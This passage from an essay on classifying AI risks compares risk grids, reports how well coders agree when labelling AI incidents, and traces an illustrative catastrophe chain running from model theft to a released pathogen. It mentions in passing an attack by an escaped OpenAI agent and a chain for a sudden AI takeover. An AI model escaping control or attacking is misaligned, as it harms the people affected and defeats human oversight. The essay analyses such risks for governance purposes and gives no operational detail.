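| Strong within and between countries | Inspectors visit every laboratory, and governments trust the results. The main remaining danger is that the model makes an error in a safety procedure and a pathogen escapes | Few people, malfunction |

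The model's capability stays the same throughout, but the main danger moves through three cells. A government that had earlier classified the problem as terrorism might keep paying for background checks on scientists when it most needed an arms treaty.

The example also shows a weakness of the third axis. Strong governance works partly by reducing the number of people who have a dangerous capability, so the two axes are not independent. Some combinations may almost never occur, such as a deadly technology that millions of people can use in a country that controls it strictly.

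### The price of more axes

Three axes with three values each give 27 combinations, and a fourth would give 81. Chin uses seven axes, which allow 192 combinations, to classify six risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use three stages, which allow 105 combinations, and work through five examples. Most combinations in a large scheme will therefore have no examples, and it may be unclear whether that is because they are impossible or because nobody has thought about them.

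The MIT repository is a good test, because its three causal axes also make 27 cells and Slattery and colleagues have published the results. Two cells contain 32% of the classified risks, while seven contain less than 2% each. If the axes were independent, the share in each cell would be roughly the product of the shares on each axis. Intentional harm by people after deployment would then make up 38% × 35% × 62%, or about 8%, of the classified risks, but it makes up 18%.

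| Risks after deployment | Share if the axes were independent | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| People, intentional | 8% | 18% |
| People, unintentional | 8% | 4% |
| AI, intentional | 9% | 5% |
| AI, unintentional | 9% | 14% |

Writers mostly imagine people doing harm on purpose and AI doing it by mistake. Where the intent is clear, someone who knew only whether a person or an AI caused a risk could guess the intent correctly about 70% of the time. The intent axis therefore adds less information than it seems to. But the exceptions to this pattern may be the most useful part of the table. For example, intentional harm by AI before deployment is one of the seven nearly empty cells, and the attack by OpenAI's escaped agent arguably belongs there.

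Another drawback is that people may disagree about where a case belongs. One person classified each risk in the repository, consulting the team where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children, taken from databases of real incidents, and checked the agreement between coders on 150 of them. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed, where it fell below the usual threshold of 0.80. The paper therefore treats any finding that depends on the type of failure as provisional. This suggests that incidents are harder to classify reliably by cause than by harm,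 since a news report usually makes it clear who was hurt but may not explain why.

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had two experts label each of 2,285 incidents by entity, intent, timing, level of risk and subject. The experts' agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, they agreed about 87% of the time. The figure covers all the labels together, so it doesn't show which axis the experts disagreed on most. It may also be too high, because a language model had suggested labels before the experts began, and two people who start from the same suggestion are more likely to agree.

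Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to label all 54,386 incidents in their collection. On test cases, it matched the experts' final labels 80% of the time for entity, 78% for intent, 94% for timing and 54% for level of risk. Timing is probably the easiest because news reports mostly concern systems already in use. If the errors were independent, the model would get entity, intent and timing all right 59% of the time, and all four labels right 32% of the time. Errors probably cluster in the difficult cases, which would make the true figures somewhat higher, but each extra axis still adds a chance of putting an incident in the wrong cell.

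None of these studies tested whether coders agree on how many people hold a capability or on whether an incentive was the main cause. Both judgments look harder than deciding whether a system was already in use.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database offers several classifications side by side because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues think that several classifications can be useful, since each helps answer a different question, but that inconsistent definitions of an "incident" cause more trouble because they can determine what a company must report by law. They leave open whether categories can cover everything without overlapping and still be detailed enough to be informative.

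### Tracing the steps instead

A catastrophe may also pass through several cells. The table gives an imaginary example with illustrative probabilities, each conditional on the previous step having happened.

| Step | Cell | Chance | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company neglects security to keep up with a rival | Few people, incentives | 50% | Security rules for every company |
| A thief steals its model and publishes it | Few people, malice | 20% | Better protection of the model |
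| Someone who downloads the model makes and releases a pathogen | Many people, malice | 10% | Checks on buyers of biological materials |
| The pathogen spreads around the world | None | 30% | Early detection, vaccines and cleaner indoor air |

The chance of the whole sequence is 0.3%, and halving the chance of any step would halve it. An analyst who had to put the sequence in one cell would probably choose malice among many people, and might then overlook the company's security. The final step fits no cell, because the grid has no axis for how harm spreads.

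Chin draws a similar chain for biological weapons. A developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. Developers could limit the tool's capabilities at the start, and governments could prepare for a pandemic at the end. The chain is more useful than the labels "intentional", "competent" and "linear" because a particular organisation can act at each step.

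Chin acknowledges that each chain covers only one scenario and includes no probabilities. Assigning probabilities to the steps can mislead an analyst who forgets the other routes to the same disaster. A chain of ten steps, each with a 50% chance, has only about a 0.1% chance of happening. But with a hundred independent routes like it, the chance that at least one happens is about 9%.

Some dangers also lack clear steps. In Chin's chain for conflict between countries, an AI race raises tensions until war breaks out, but almost any event could trigger the war. The chain for a sudden AI takeover comes from a work of fiction. A fragile world would be even harder to divide into steps, because many different failures could bring it down.

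Chains are most useful once someone has identified a danger, and a grid can help people think of more. A government could use the nine cells to look for cases it had missed, write down the governance it assumed for each, and trace only the most serious cases step by step. It would then examine a handful of chains instead of finding 27 examples and getting its experts to agree on where each belongs.
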